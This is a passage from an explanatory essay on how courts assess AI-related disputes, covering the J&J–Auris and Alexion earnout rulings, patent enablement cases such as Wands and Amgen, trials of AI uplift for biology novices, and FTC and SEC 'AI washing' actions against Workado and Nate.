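J&J replied that it had spent $2.25 billion on the Auris program. Will found that this included $112 million for the Verb robot and instrument research, $90 million to buy the rest of Verb, and $89 million in legal fees, some of them for this lawsuit. J&J had spent a third of the total after abandoning iPlatform. The buyer of an AI company could make the same argument by citing the computing bill for its whole research division.

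Will didn't treat every decision that turned out badly as a breach. J&J needed FDA clearance for a catheter before Monarch could be used to destroy diseased tissue. It spent months trying to persuade the agency that the catheter needed no new clinical trial, and failed. It also left Monarch's urology team 15% short of staff. She found both choices commercially reasonable when J&J made them.

### Would iPlatform have made it?

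J&J argued that iPlatform would have failed anyway because its arms could collide, it ran hot and the system was sometimes unstable. Will was skeptical, partly because of the timing. When J&J wrote off the milestones, it blamed a change in FDA policy in its internal memo, and executives looked for old evidence of technical flaws only after Fortis had sued. J&J had also examined the robot before the purchase and still given the first milestone an 85% chance.

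There was also direct evidence. An earlier prototype had completed the operations needed for the first milestone before the sale closed. Between mid-2019 and early 2020, surgeons completed 40 more operations on cadavers with iPlatform, and a J&J document from September 2021 stated that the robot should be capable of the simpler operations. Will gave little weight to the criticisms of J&J's technical expert, who had never operated iPlatform and had seen it only once, in passing. She believed the engineer who had run the project, despite his financial stake in the result.

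J&J had failed to produce records of hundreds of other trial operations. Fortis asked Will to assume that those operations had succeeded. She refused because she did not find that J&J had destroyed anything deliberately or recklessly, and she treated the gap as neutral. Fortis had enough other evidence to win. In a closer case, treating missing records as neutral would hurt whoever has the burden of proof, normally the founders.

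The table shows how she ruled on each milestone.

| Milestone | Maximum payment | Trial ruling |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform: one upper and one lower abdominal operation, by end of 2021 | $400 million | J&J's breach caused the miss |
| iPlatform: four harder categories of surgery, by end of 2023 | $150 million each | J&J's breach caused the misses |
| Either robot: removing growths from the digestive tract, by end of 2023 | $150 million | J&J's breach caused the miss |
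| Monarch: urology, by end of 2020 | $100 million | No breach |
| Monarch: destroying soft tissue, by end of 2022 | $100 million | No breach, but fraud |
| Two sales targets | $500 million each | Breach, but no proof that it caused the misses |

J&J broke the contract on the sales targets by taking the cost of the earnout into account. The sellers were still awarded nothing for those targets, because a robot close to FDA clearance may be years from selling well. The ruling on the digestive-tract milestone is the weakest. Will acknowledged that iPlatform was perhaps least prepared for that milestone, and the best evidence for the ruling was an operation that the Monarch team had performed on a live pig four years before the deadline.

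### The death J&J did not mention

In January 2019, while negotiating the price, Gorsky told Moll that the soft-tissue milestone was so certain to be met that J&J regarded the $100 million attached to it as an "effective up front" payment. A patient in a study of the catheter had died the month before, and the FDA had opened an investigation. J&J's deal team had heard about the death ten days before Gorsky's offer, but J&J told Moll only after the sale had closed.

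Will called this fraud by active concealment. She treated most of J&J's other assurances, including a promise of access to its "global candy store" of resources, as ordinary sales talk. Gorsky's forecast was different because J&J knew specific facts that made the forecast doubtful and didn't disclose them. If a buyer's internal tests suggest an AI milestone can't be reached, its executives shouldn't tell the founders they are almost certain to get the money.

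Auris could sue over a remark J&J made in negotiations because only J&J had declared in the contract that it was not relying on anything the other side said outside it. Founders who sign the usual version, in which both sides make this declaration, may lose that claim.

### The FDA closes a route

With interest, Will's award came to more than $1 billion. J&J appealed, and its best argument was about a few words in the milestones.

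Each regulatory milestone required "510(k) premarket notification", in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In August 2019, four months after the sale closed, the FDA told J&J that it would no longer accept new surgical robots through this procedure, and confirmed the next month that this included iPlatform. iPlatform would need De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device and often requires more evidence. J&J's own staff expected the change to delay Verb by about two months, and iPlatform's schedule had five months to spare.

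Will thought the parties hadn't bargained over the route and that the obvious aim was FDA approval. She relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty in every Delaware contract that courts can use to fill gaps. On her reading, J&J had to seek De Novo approval for the first milestone, and getting it would have earned the payment.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the contract had no gap to fill (LeGrow 2026, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). The contract repeatedly required 510(k) clearance and allowed J&J to take FDA "developments" into account. The FDA had also been publicly signaling a change in policy. The covenant covers only events that the parties could not have anticipated, so the sellers' failure to consider this one did not help them.

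The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported J&J, argued in its brief to the court that the FDA's routes differ vastly in risk, cost and timing, according to its summary, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors*. That is a good general reason for judges to be cautious about adding terms, but a weak one here, because J&J had predicted so short a delay. Will's decision probably came closer to what the parties would have agreed to if someone had raised the problem in 2019. But the Supreme Court's rule is easier to plan around, because the sellers' lawyers could have added "or any equivalent approval".

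The ruling removed $300 million from the award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Mergers & Acquisitions Update* (2026). The awards for the later iPlatform milestones survived, although those milestones also required 510(k) clearance. A robot with De Novo approval can serve as the existing device for later 510(k) applications, so a first De Novo approval would have made 510(k) clearance possible again. LeGrow upheld the fraud finding and the finding that J&J had broken its express promise of priority efforts toward those milestones. The final judgment, entered on January 26, 2026, was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

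### When the evaluator changes the test

This problem is likely to arise often with AI milestones, because benchmarks change faster than FDA procedures. Suppose a buyer owes founders $300 million if their model scores 70% on version 2 of a benchmark, as measured by a named evaluator, by the end of 2028. In 2027 the evaluator discovers that the answers have leaked, withdraws version 2 and offers only version 3, which is harder. The founders' model scores 74% on version 3.

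The founders have plainly built what the buyer wanted, but under the Auris ruling they would probably still lose. People who follow AI know that evaluators replace and correct their tests, so a judge could hardly call the change unforeseeable. The founders would have a better chance if the contract named the benchmark but no version.

The same strictness can hurt the buyer. If the evaluator keeps version 2 but allows ten times as much computing per question, a model that used to score 60% might reach 72% even though the model itself hasn't improved. The buyer would then have to pay under a contract that requires only "a score of 70% as published by the evaluator".

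The parties should therefore say what happens if the evaluator changes its tasks, scoring or limits, closes down, or stops testing outside models. The simplest solution is to keep a private copy of the original test. If they accept a successor instead, they need a way to adjust the pass mark, like the one in the rewritten $50 million clause, and someone to apply it.

### Alexion's abandoned drug

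J&J's promise was what lawyers call inward-facing, because it compared J&J's efforts with its own usual practice. Auris had first asked for an outward-facing promise, which compares the buyer with other companies in the industry. The drug maker Alexion had made an outward-facing promise when it bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million, plus up to $800 million if an antibody called ALXN1830 passed a series of milestones.

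Alexion ended the program in December 2021, after AstraZeneca bought the company, citing early data on the drug's safety and commercial prospects. But according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million*, people inside Alexion and a consultant it had hired thought there was enough evidence to continue. Alexion had also cut its internal estimates of the drug's chance of success, from 30% to 10% in one disease and from 34% to 10% in another.

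After a seven-day trial, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled in September 2024 that ending the program "fell short of the typical efforts" of a hypothetical company in Alexion's position. AstraZeneca's wish to save money after the merger could explain the decision, but a typical developer of the drug would not have had that reason. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca's Alexion loses $130M to Syntimmune shareholders in post-merger payment suit* reports that she also awarded $130 million for the first milestone, which the sellers said the drug had reached but Alexion had not paid for.

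Buyers win some of these cases. In March 2026 another judge in the same court ruled that Astellas, a Japanese drug maker, did not owe $115 million in milestone payments, according to Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026).

An inward-facing promise would usually be easier to enforce against an AI company. The founders could demand the buyer's records and compare how it treated their model with how it treated its flagship. To prove what a typical AI company would have done, they would need to know how rivals divide their computing power, which rivals keep secret. But a buyer could keep an inward-facing promise while neglecting all its projects equally, so Auris was wise to insist on the word "priority".

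### What a 60% chance is worth

Suppose a judge finds that a buyer broke its promise, and that the model would otherwise have had a 60% chance of earning the founders $300 million. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the founders would get the full $300 million, because the chance was above 50%. If the judge instead multiplies the payment by that chance, they would get $180 million.

| Chance without the breach | All-or-nothing | Weighted |
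|---|---|---|
| 45% | $0 | $135 million |
| 60% | $300 million | $180 million |
| 90% | $300 million | $270 million |

The Delaware cases support $180 million. For the first iPlatform milestone, J&J had estimated an 85% chance before the purchase and Auris's bank had estimated 65%. Will used the average, 75%, and awarded $300 million of the possible $400 million. She awarded $900 million in contract damages, according to Quinn Emanuel, out of a possible $1.15 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the award for the first milestone but upheld her method for the rest. In June 2025 Zurn also used what the Delaware Court of Chancery calls an "expected value approach", and awarded more than $180 million for Alexion's failure to keep trying.

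The contract paid either $300 million or nothing, so founders would object, correctly, that they could never have received $180 million. But the all-or-nothing rule gives buyers bad incentives. A buyer could cancel a project that had a 45% chance of reaching the milestone and pay nothing, even though the founders had given up part of their price for that chance.

The founders still have to show with reasonable certainty that the breach harmed them. Will first found that iPlatform would likely have reached each milestone, and then reduced the payment for uncertainty, so her ruling doesn't settle what happens when success was unlikely. Alexion's earlier estimates of 30% and 34% suggest that sellers can recover for a chance below one half, but that is a trial court's decision. Founders with a 60% chance have a much stronger claim.

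If one milestone depends on another, the chances multiply. If the first has a 60% chance of being reached, and the second has a 60% chance once the first is reached, the second has a 36% chance at the outset. A $300 million payment on the second milestone would then have an expected value of $108 million.

The calculation also changes if the buyer gives a project too few resources instead of cancelling it. Suppose the buyer supplies half the promised computing, which cuts the chance of success from 60% to 20%. Out of 100 such projects, 20 would still succeed, and each would earn its founders $300 million. Of the 80 that failed, 40 would have succeeded with the promised computing (assuming that extra computing never hurts). A failed project therefore had a 50% chance of succeeding if the buyer had kept its promise, so the right award is $150 million. Awarding $180 million would overpay the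 founders on average, because some under-resourced projects still earn the full payment.

Will used estimates from the time of the merger, which have the advantage that nobody prepared them for a lawsuit. In AI, such estimates can be badly out of date by the deadline, as Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was. If the parties had put a 20% chance on a milestone that every serious competitor then passed, an award of $60 million would be much too small. A judge has some room to correct this, because in *Siga v. PharmAthene* (2015) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed events after a breach as evidence of what the parties could reasonably have expected.

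### Reconstructing research that nobody did

Courts should be able to judge effort in AI development about as well as they did for iPlatform, and perhaps better. A developer's systems usually record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long, and its employees often explain why in their messages. The founders should compare these records with those for the buyer's own priority model, as Will compared iPlatform with Velys.

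Totals can mislead, though, because a buyer could supply every chip it had promised but let other teams interrupt the start-up's work, or keep the headcount steady while moving the three best researchers elsewhere. It could also make the team rebuild everything in the buyer's own software, much as Verb's engineers insisted on rewriting iPlatform's code. If the buyer uses the start-up's methods in its flagship model and that model passes the test, the parties will disagree about whether the milestone was reached. J&J's contract settled this question for sales by counting Verb's revenue toward the targets, and an AI contract should say whether the buyer's own models count toward each milestone.

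Deciding whether a model would have reached the threshold is much harder. Surgeons had already operated with iPlatform, so Will was mostly asking whether a machine that worked in the laboratory would have passed FDA review on time. But if the buyer cancels an AI project before the main training run, there may be no model to test. Sometimes the missing piece is small enough for a tester to add later and try, like the retrieval tool in the virus database example. But a large training run could cost more than the milestone is worth. It also wouldn't show what the original team would have done, because anyone who tried it now would know about methods that other researchers had discovered since.

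The best substitute is probably a comparison with similar teams. If four of five companies with comparable staff and computing power passed the same test by the deadline, 80% is a reasonable first estimate of the start-up's chance of passing, which the judge can adjust for its early results. The sample will be small, and the true rate could be lower because companies that failed may not have published their scores. A judge should ask to see this comparison before relying on an expert's forecast.

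Founders can avoid most of the reconstruction by bargaining for specific resources. The contract could guarantee a set number of chip-hours each quarter, keep named researchers on the project, and require the buyer to preserve training records and saved versions of the model. It could also require the buyer to pay a fixed sum for breaking those terms, so that a judge would mostly have to read logs. Delaware courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate, but they don't enforce penalties. If both sides put the chance of success at 60% when they signed, a fixed sum of $180 million would be much easier to defend than the full $300 million.

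## Deciding whether others could repeat the result: patent enablement

In a patent case, a judge may have to decide whether strangers could get the inventor's result by following written instructions, rather than what one particular team would have achieved, as in some earnout cases. Some claims about AI are also predictions about strangers, such as a developer's claim that its model lets "anyone" prepare a tax return.

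A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must publish a description of the invention, called the specification, that enables others to make and use it. Numbered claims at the end define what the inventor controls. To decide whether the specification enables a claim, a court takes roughly these steps.

1. The court interprets the claim to establish everything it covers, which lawyers call its full scope.
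2. It imagines a person of ordinary skill in the field, a competent practitioner who knows the published work but is not unusually inventive.
3. It gives that person the specification and whatever people in the field knew on the filing date. Methods that somebody discovered later do not count.
4. It asks whether the person could make and use the invention across the full scope of the claim, not just in the versions the inventor tried.
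5. It allows a reasonable amount of trial and error. If the person would need "undue experimentation", the claim is invalid.

### Four out of nine, or four out of 143

The leading case on undue experimentation is the Federal Circuit's *In Re Jack R. Wands, Vincent R. Zurawski, Jr., and Hubert J.P. Schoemaker* (1988). The three inventors had applied for a patent on a hepatitis B test that used a class of antibody that binds very tightly to a protein on the virus. Laboratories make such antibodies by immunizing mice, fusing their antibody-producing cells with tumor cells, and screening the resulting cell lines for those that produce the desired antibody. The Patent Office accepted that these methods were well known but thought they succeeded too rarely.

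The inventors had produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the protein. They examined nine further, found four that met every requirement of the claim, and froze the rest. The office's appeal board calculated the success rate as four out of 143, or 2.8%. The inventors calculated it as four out of nine, or 44%. They did not finish measuring two of the other five, which might also have qualified.

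The court sided with the inventors. It called the board's treatment of the frozen cell lines "strained and unduly harsh" because, under that approach, an inventor who saved more untested samples would appear to have a less reliable method. It also thought the board had counted the wrong thing, since people in the field used "experiment" to mean the whole attempt to make an antibody, from mouse to finished cell line. The inventors had carried out that process three times and succeeded each time. The judges added that even a 2.8% success rate would not by itself have made the experimentation undue, because no numerical cutoff separates reasonable experimentation from undue experimentation.

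They considered eight factors instead, which courts now call the Wands factors. The table sets each one beside the evidence in the case.

| Factor | Evidence in Wands |
|---|---|
| Amount of experimentation needed | The full process worked three times out of three |
| Guidance in the specification | An earlier patent, which the application incorporated, described the procedure in detail |
| Working examples | Several, including a cell line in a public collection |
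| Nature of the invention | Screening many cell lines was a normal part of the work |
| Existing knowledge | All the methods were well known |
| Skill of people in the field | High |
| Predictability | The first four cell fusions failed and the next six worked |
| Breadth of the claims | All tightly binding antibodies of one class against one viral protein |

Judge Pauline Newman (not the inventor Joseph Newman) dissented because of the last factor. The inventors had argued that they were very unlikely to have picked the only four good cell lines out of 143 by luck. The chance would have been about 1 in 130,000 if they had chosen the nine at random, but the Patent Office pointed out that nobody had shown they did. Newman thought the argument missed the real question anyway, which for her was whether four examples justified a claim to every such antibody.

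An AI developer's test records can lead to the same dispute about counting. If a company runs a model on 143 jobs, checks nine results and finds four good ones, a success rate of 2.8% would wrongly count the 134 unchecked results as failures. The rate among the checked results is 44%, but nine results are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the company picked them at random, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 79%. The best response is to check more of the remaining results, which is usually much easier for a model's output than for a frozen cell line.

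### Paper, wood and bamboo

In *The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that went far beyond its examples. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made the glowing part of an electric lamp from carbonized paper and from wood carbon, but they claimed every carbonized "fibrous or textile material" for that use. The patent's owner sued a company that used Thomas Edison's lamps, which contained carbonized bamboo.

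Edison and his assistants had spent months looking for that material. They examined more than 6,000 kinds of plant growth, and the only suitable ones he found were about three species of bamboo, one cane from the Amazon and one or two agave fibers. He tried 30 or 40 woods and gave them up as hopeless. The bamboo worked because its fibers ran nearly parallel and its cells were small, though the Court found that the fibers themselves were a disadvantage.

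Sawyer and Man could properly claim carbonized paper, which they had used. To claim all fibrous materials, they would have needed to discover some general quality that made those materials suitable. Their specification did not identify one, so a reader would have had to repeat Edison's search to learn which other plants worked.

Sawyer and Man's working examples proved only that some fibrous materials could be made to glow. Inventors naturally report what worked, so a list of successes is little evidence about the materials they didn't test. The Court also worried that such a broad patent would discourage later inventors. If it had covered all fibrous materials, Edison would have had less reason to look for a better one.

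### Amgen's 26 antibodies

In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously applied the same rule to Amgen's patents on antibodies that lower cholesterol. The antibodies attach to particular places on a protein called PCSK9 and stop it from binding to a receptor that removes cholesterol from the blood. Amgen claimed every antibody that did both. According to the Patent Office's instructions to its staff, *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (USPTO, 2024), the specification identified 26 antibodies by their chemical sequences, but the claims covered millions.

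Amgen had also described how to find more, by generating candidates and testing each one. The Court regarded this as a research assignment rather than a set of instructions, and wrote, "The more one claims, the more one must enable." An inventor does not have to describe every member of a class. One or a few examples may be enough if the specification also identifies a general quality that reliably makes the others work, but Amgen had not identified one.

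Amgen is hard to reconcile completely with Wands, in which the court also expected readers to make antibodies and screen them. The Federal Circuit has said that the two decisions are consistent and that the facts differed. One difference is that someone running the hepatitis test in Wands needed only one good antibody, and the process had produced one each time. In Amgen, the patentee claimed every antibody that performed the specified function, including those its rivals found independently. But the Wands claims were broad too, and Newman's objection to them looks stronger after Amgen.

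The Patent Office applies the rule to every technology. One of its examples is a claim to software for telepathic communication that contained 47 "or" clauses. If each clause offers two choices, the claim covers 2⁴⁷, or about 141 trillion, versions. An AI model advertised as working "in any language, for any industry, with any software" likewise has to work in an enormous number of combinations, and a demonstration covers only one of them.

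Another case involved a patent claim to a botulinum toxin treatment that had to work in "50% or greater" of patients. The court read this as covering every rate up to 100%. The specification had at most three examples above 50%, and the Patent Office's board found that a skilled person could not get beyond 62% without undue experimentation, so the claim failed. A judge should not read an AI contract this way, because a model that succeeds 55% of the time meets a buyer's requirement of at least 50%.

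### Two patent appeals in 2026

A Patent Office examiner first decides whether a specification enables a claim, and the office's board hears appeals. If a granted patent reaches court, a jury may decide the underlying facts, such as what people in the field knew and how much work the experiments would take. A challenger must prove those facts by clear and convincing evidence. Whether the facts establish enablement is a question of law, so appeals judges decide it afresh, but they generally accept factual findings that the evidence could support.

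Two recent drug cases show how much this matters. In each, a jury upheld the patents and awarded damages, and the trial judge then overturned the verdict for lack of enablement. The Federal Circuit reinstated only one of the verdicts. National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Finds Method-of-Treatment Claims Including In Vivo Dosing Limitations* (2026) calls them mirror-image cases.

Teva's patents claimed a method of treating headaches with humanized antibodies that block a protein called CGRP. Scientists alter humanized antibodies so that the human immune system will accept them. The specification described only one such antibody. Eli Lilly, which sells a competing drug, argued that finding all the others would take far too much screening. In *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026), the Federal Circuit assumed this was true but still ruled for Teva. Teva was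 not claiming the antibodies themselves, and a skilled reader would have understood from the specification that all of them treat headaches. This was the general quality that Amgen lacked, and it made the single example enough. The jury had awarded $176.5 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reverses JMOL and Reinstates Jury Verdict in Teva v. Lilly*.

Lilly had also undermined its own argument by telling the Patent Office, in a challenge to a different group of Teva's patents, that antibodies of this type were "well known" and that humanizing them was routine. The Federal Circuit relied on those statements in holding that a jury could believe the same thing. An AI developer that tells customers its model has made a job routine could have similar trouble persuading a court that the job still takes an expert.

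Wyeth's patents claimed a way of treating lung cancers that had become resistant to two older drugs. The claims required a daily dose that would have a therapeutic effect in a patient. The specification gave three example compounds but reported testing them only on cells in a laboratory. It suggested total daily doses from about 1 to 1,000 milligrams and left the choice to the doctor. At trial, one inventor agreed that the laboratory tests had used one compound at concentrations five times higher than patients could tolerate. In *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026), the Federal Circuit held that the laboratory results did not enable a claim about treating patients, and Wyeth lost its $107.5 million verdict.

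Wyeth lost with three examples and Teva won with one, so the number of examples did not decide the outcomes. Teva could explain why its example represented the rest of the class, whereas Wyeth had no reliable way to infer effects in patients from results in cell cultures.

### Novices with and without a model

AI raises a problem like Wyeth's, because a model may do well on written questions and still be of little help in a laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). That result did not show whether a beginner could use a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. Governments and AI companies want to know because a model that could help a beginner do this work could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

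Enablement law does not govern whether a novice with a given AI model can do X, but a court could borrow its structure. The question has no definite answer until somebody defines the novice, what the novice could do without the model, how much effort is allowed and what X includes.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from June to August 2025 and specified all four. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. Both groups could use ordinary websites, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with some of their safety filters off. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The table compares the trial's design with the parts of the enablement test.

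| Enablement | The question about AI | The trial's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person of ordinary skill | Who is using the model? | Mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience |
| Knowledge at the filing date | What could they do without it? | Whatever the internet allowed in summer 2025, without AI |
| Undue experimentation | How much time and how many attempts? | 39 sessions of four hours, with unlimited attempts |
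| Full scope | What counts as doing it? | Finishing all three core tasks |

Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached nearly every intermediate step. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

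Too few people finished to show whether the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made completion much less likely or more than twice as likely. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

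Under the ordinary civil standard, a party that had to prove the models helped novices finish would win or lose depending on which analysis the judge accepted. If all completion rates were equally plausible beforehand, the nine completions alone imply only about a 37% probability that the models improved a novice's chance of finishing. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to evidence from all five tasks, which put that probability at 78%. The combined analysis makes better use of the data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people finished, and it assumes that success on one task carries information about the others. Before relying on the 78%, a judge should want both sides' experts to address that assumption.

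A second study had novices answer biology questions on a computer and got much clearer results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On one virology test the average score rose from 5% to 28%, although models made little difference on a test that required long written answers. Like Wyeth's cell experiments, the study made sound measurements of something narrower than the claim people want to make. It is good evidence that models help beginners answer biology questions, but it does not establish that beginners can do the laboratory work.

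### Claims that a model can do "anything"

The enablement cases are most useful when a company bases a claim of general ability on a few successes. If a developer says its model can build any ordinary business application and shows 26 it has built, a judge could ask, as the Supreme Court asked Amgen, why anyone should expect the others to work.

The developer could have one good answer that Amgen lacked, a random sample. If it drew the 26 projects at random from a list of ordinary business applications and the model completed every one, the failure rate on that list is probably below 11%. The sample can then stand in for the general quality, so the developer does not need to explain why the model works. If the developer instead picked the best 26 from 900 attempts, those projects show only that the model sometimes succeeds. The buyer should therefore ask for the full list of attempts before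 hiring an expert to study the successful ones.

Some failures would not make the claim false in any useful sense. Under Federal Circuit law, a patent claim can be valid even if it covers some versions that don't work, unless there are so many that a skilled reader would need undue experimentation to avoid them. A buyer could apply a similar test to the model. A 10% failure rate is tolerable if the failures are obvious and the user can try again, but a serious problem if an accountant has to check every result to find the bad ones.

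### When the ordinary user already has AI

The analogy is much weaker when the comparison group also has AI. Patent law assesses what the ordinary skilled person knew at the filing date, however long the lawsuit lasts, but a claim about AI has no such date unless someone sets one. Suppose 40% of untrained people can finish a task with a new model, compared with 10% using web search alone and 32% using last year's free model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over web search but only eight over last year's model.

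Hong and colleagues created a group without AI by blocking it on the participants' computers and the laboratory network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI to help with the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but such a group will become harder to maintain and less like ordinary life. A court interested in the total effect of AI should still compare the model with no AI, but a court asking whether releasing one more model would make a difference should compare it with the models people already have.

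The choice of person is also open to dispute. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that studies of novices are probably the wrong way to judge the gravest risks, because help to experts matters more and would come first. That is a reasonable objection to using the trial as a general measure of danger. A patent court can assume a person of ordinary skill because patents are written for such people, but an AI regulator may be worried about someone exceptionally skilled. The regulator would have to specify which group it means, and a trial of undergraduates would be weak evidence about trained virologists.

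A more basic difference is that an AI model comes with no specification. In an enablement case, the judge has a document that the inventor could not improve after filing, and experts testify about what an imaginary reader could have done with it. What users get from a model depends partly on their prompts and persistence. A court would have to test the model, as the court did with Newman's energy machine, and testing a claim about novices would require actual people. Whether novices can do something with a model is also mostly a question of fact, so appeals judges would have less room to correct a jury's mistake than they had in Wyeth's case.

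A developer can make such a test manageable by narrowing its claim. It could replace "anyone can prepare a company's tax return" with a promise that, using a named version of the model, at least 60 of 100 randomly chosen adults with no accounting training will prepare a correct return for a randomly chosen small company within two days. It could also promise that this group will produce at least 20 more correct returns than another 100 people given web search and the best free model available on a stated date. In a few weeks, a tester could recruit the 200 people and have an accountant mark the returns. The result would not show whether the model helps accountants, so a developer that wanted to sell to them would need a different trial.

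## Deciding whether a company told the truth about its AI

A developer that advertises "anyone can prepare a company's tax return" without testing the claim may face a lawsuit over whether it was true. Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated statements about AI. According to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, started more than a dozen such cases in 2025, many of them over claims made to other businesses.

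These cases should be easier than earnout disputes because nobody has to work out what research would have achieved if it had been done. The decider asks what the statement meant and whether it was true when the company made it.

### The legal routes

The table gives a simplified version of the main routes in the United States. English law has close equivalents for most of them.

| Route | Who usually brings the case | What they must show |
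|---|---|---|
| False advertising | Competitors | A false or misleading statement of fact that is likely to influence buyers and hurt the competitor |
| Consumer protection | Regulators, state attorneys general, customers | A statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them |
| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors, investors | A false statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly |
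| Contract misrepresentation | The other party to the contract | A false statement of fact that led them to sign |

The routes differ most when nobody has good evidence. Most claimants have to prove that the statement was false, so they lose if nobody tested the product. The FTC can also win by showing that the company made an objective claim without a reasonable basis, even if the product turns out to work. Private claimants usually can't win this way. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a California appeals court held that they must prove the claim was false.

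A statement about the future can also contain a statement of present fact. In *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), the software company EDS had told a British broadcaster that it could deliver a customer service system in about nine months. An English judge held that this implied EDS had properly worked out the schedule, and found that its salesman knew it hadn't. The contract limited damages to £30 million, but the limit did not apply to fraud, and the case settled for £318 million. An AI developer that promises a capability "by March" could lose for the same reason if its engineers had never estimated how long the work would take.

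### Fact or sales talk

All of these routes exclude vague praise that no reasonable buyer would rely on, which US lawyers call puffery. The usual test is whether the statement is specific enough to prove true or false.

A company that says its AI is "98% accurate" is making a factual claim. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a US appeals court held that a grass seed advertisement promising "50% less mowing" was specific and measurable, and the same reasoning applies to a percentage for software. The company may still argue about what the 98% refers to.

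"Fully automated" is also a factual claim, because someone can count how often a person did the work. The SEC treated a similar statement as factual in its settled case against Presto Automation in January 2025 (cited in Global Investigations Review's *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing*, 2025). Presto had claimed that its voice assistant eliminated human order-taking at drive-through restaurants, but people were helping with most orders.

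The term "self-driving" is harder to judge because it can be part of a product's name, and companies have some freedom to choose names. But California's motor vehicle regulator has ruled that a name can mislead buyers about what a car does.

"Most intelligent" is usually puffery, or sales talk, since there is no agreed measure of intelligence. In *Smith-Victor v. Sylvania* (1965), a federal court treated the claim that a lamp was "far brighter than any lamp ever before offered for home movies" as puffery, but not the claim that it had 35,000 candlepower and a ten-hour life. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), an appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a factual claim beside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it did not prove that the slogan had influenced buyers. An AI developer that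 puts "most intelligent" above a chart of benchmark scores likewise risks turning the phrase into a factual claim. If it gave its own model an hour per question and its rival's ten minutes, the chart could mislead even if every score were correct.

A broad claim can also become factual if it makes a specific comparison. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and suggested that its service could replace a human lawyer. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle.

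### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool that could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, students in Norway had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half of them generated by ChatGPT, and posted it online with their test results. Workado took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text. It sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy but never tested it on such copy. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%.

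When the FTC announced the case, it put the tool's accuracy on general text at "just 53 percent", but the complaint shows that 53.2% is the share of AI-written text the model caught. Accuracy also counts the human-written texts it classified correctly. If the 53.2% and the overall accuracy of 74.5% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognized about 96% of the human ones, so it rarely mistook human writing for AI writing. The complaint also calls the tool "barely better than a coin toss", which is fair only for customers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would be caught.

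Workado's claim was still badly wrong on either figure. But the FTC relied on tests the students had already published, and no one challenged them before a judge. Workado settled without a fine and without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from claiming any level of effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the tool's expected uses, and any results that contradict its claims. A developer that expects a dispute would benefit from keeping the same records. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require third-party testing, but it refused. The draft order, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), would have required Workado to describe its evidence on its website, but the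 final order does not.

### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to use AI to buy things from any online store. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked him in February 2020 for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger answered that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand at the time.

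If that is true, order records and contractors' pay would be enough to prove it, without an AI expert. Nate also had an internal dashboard showing its automation rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees that the figures were a trade secret. Internal records can also show what an executive knew, which no test of the software could.

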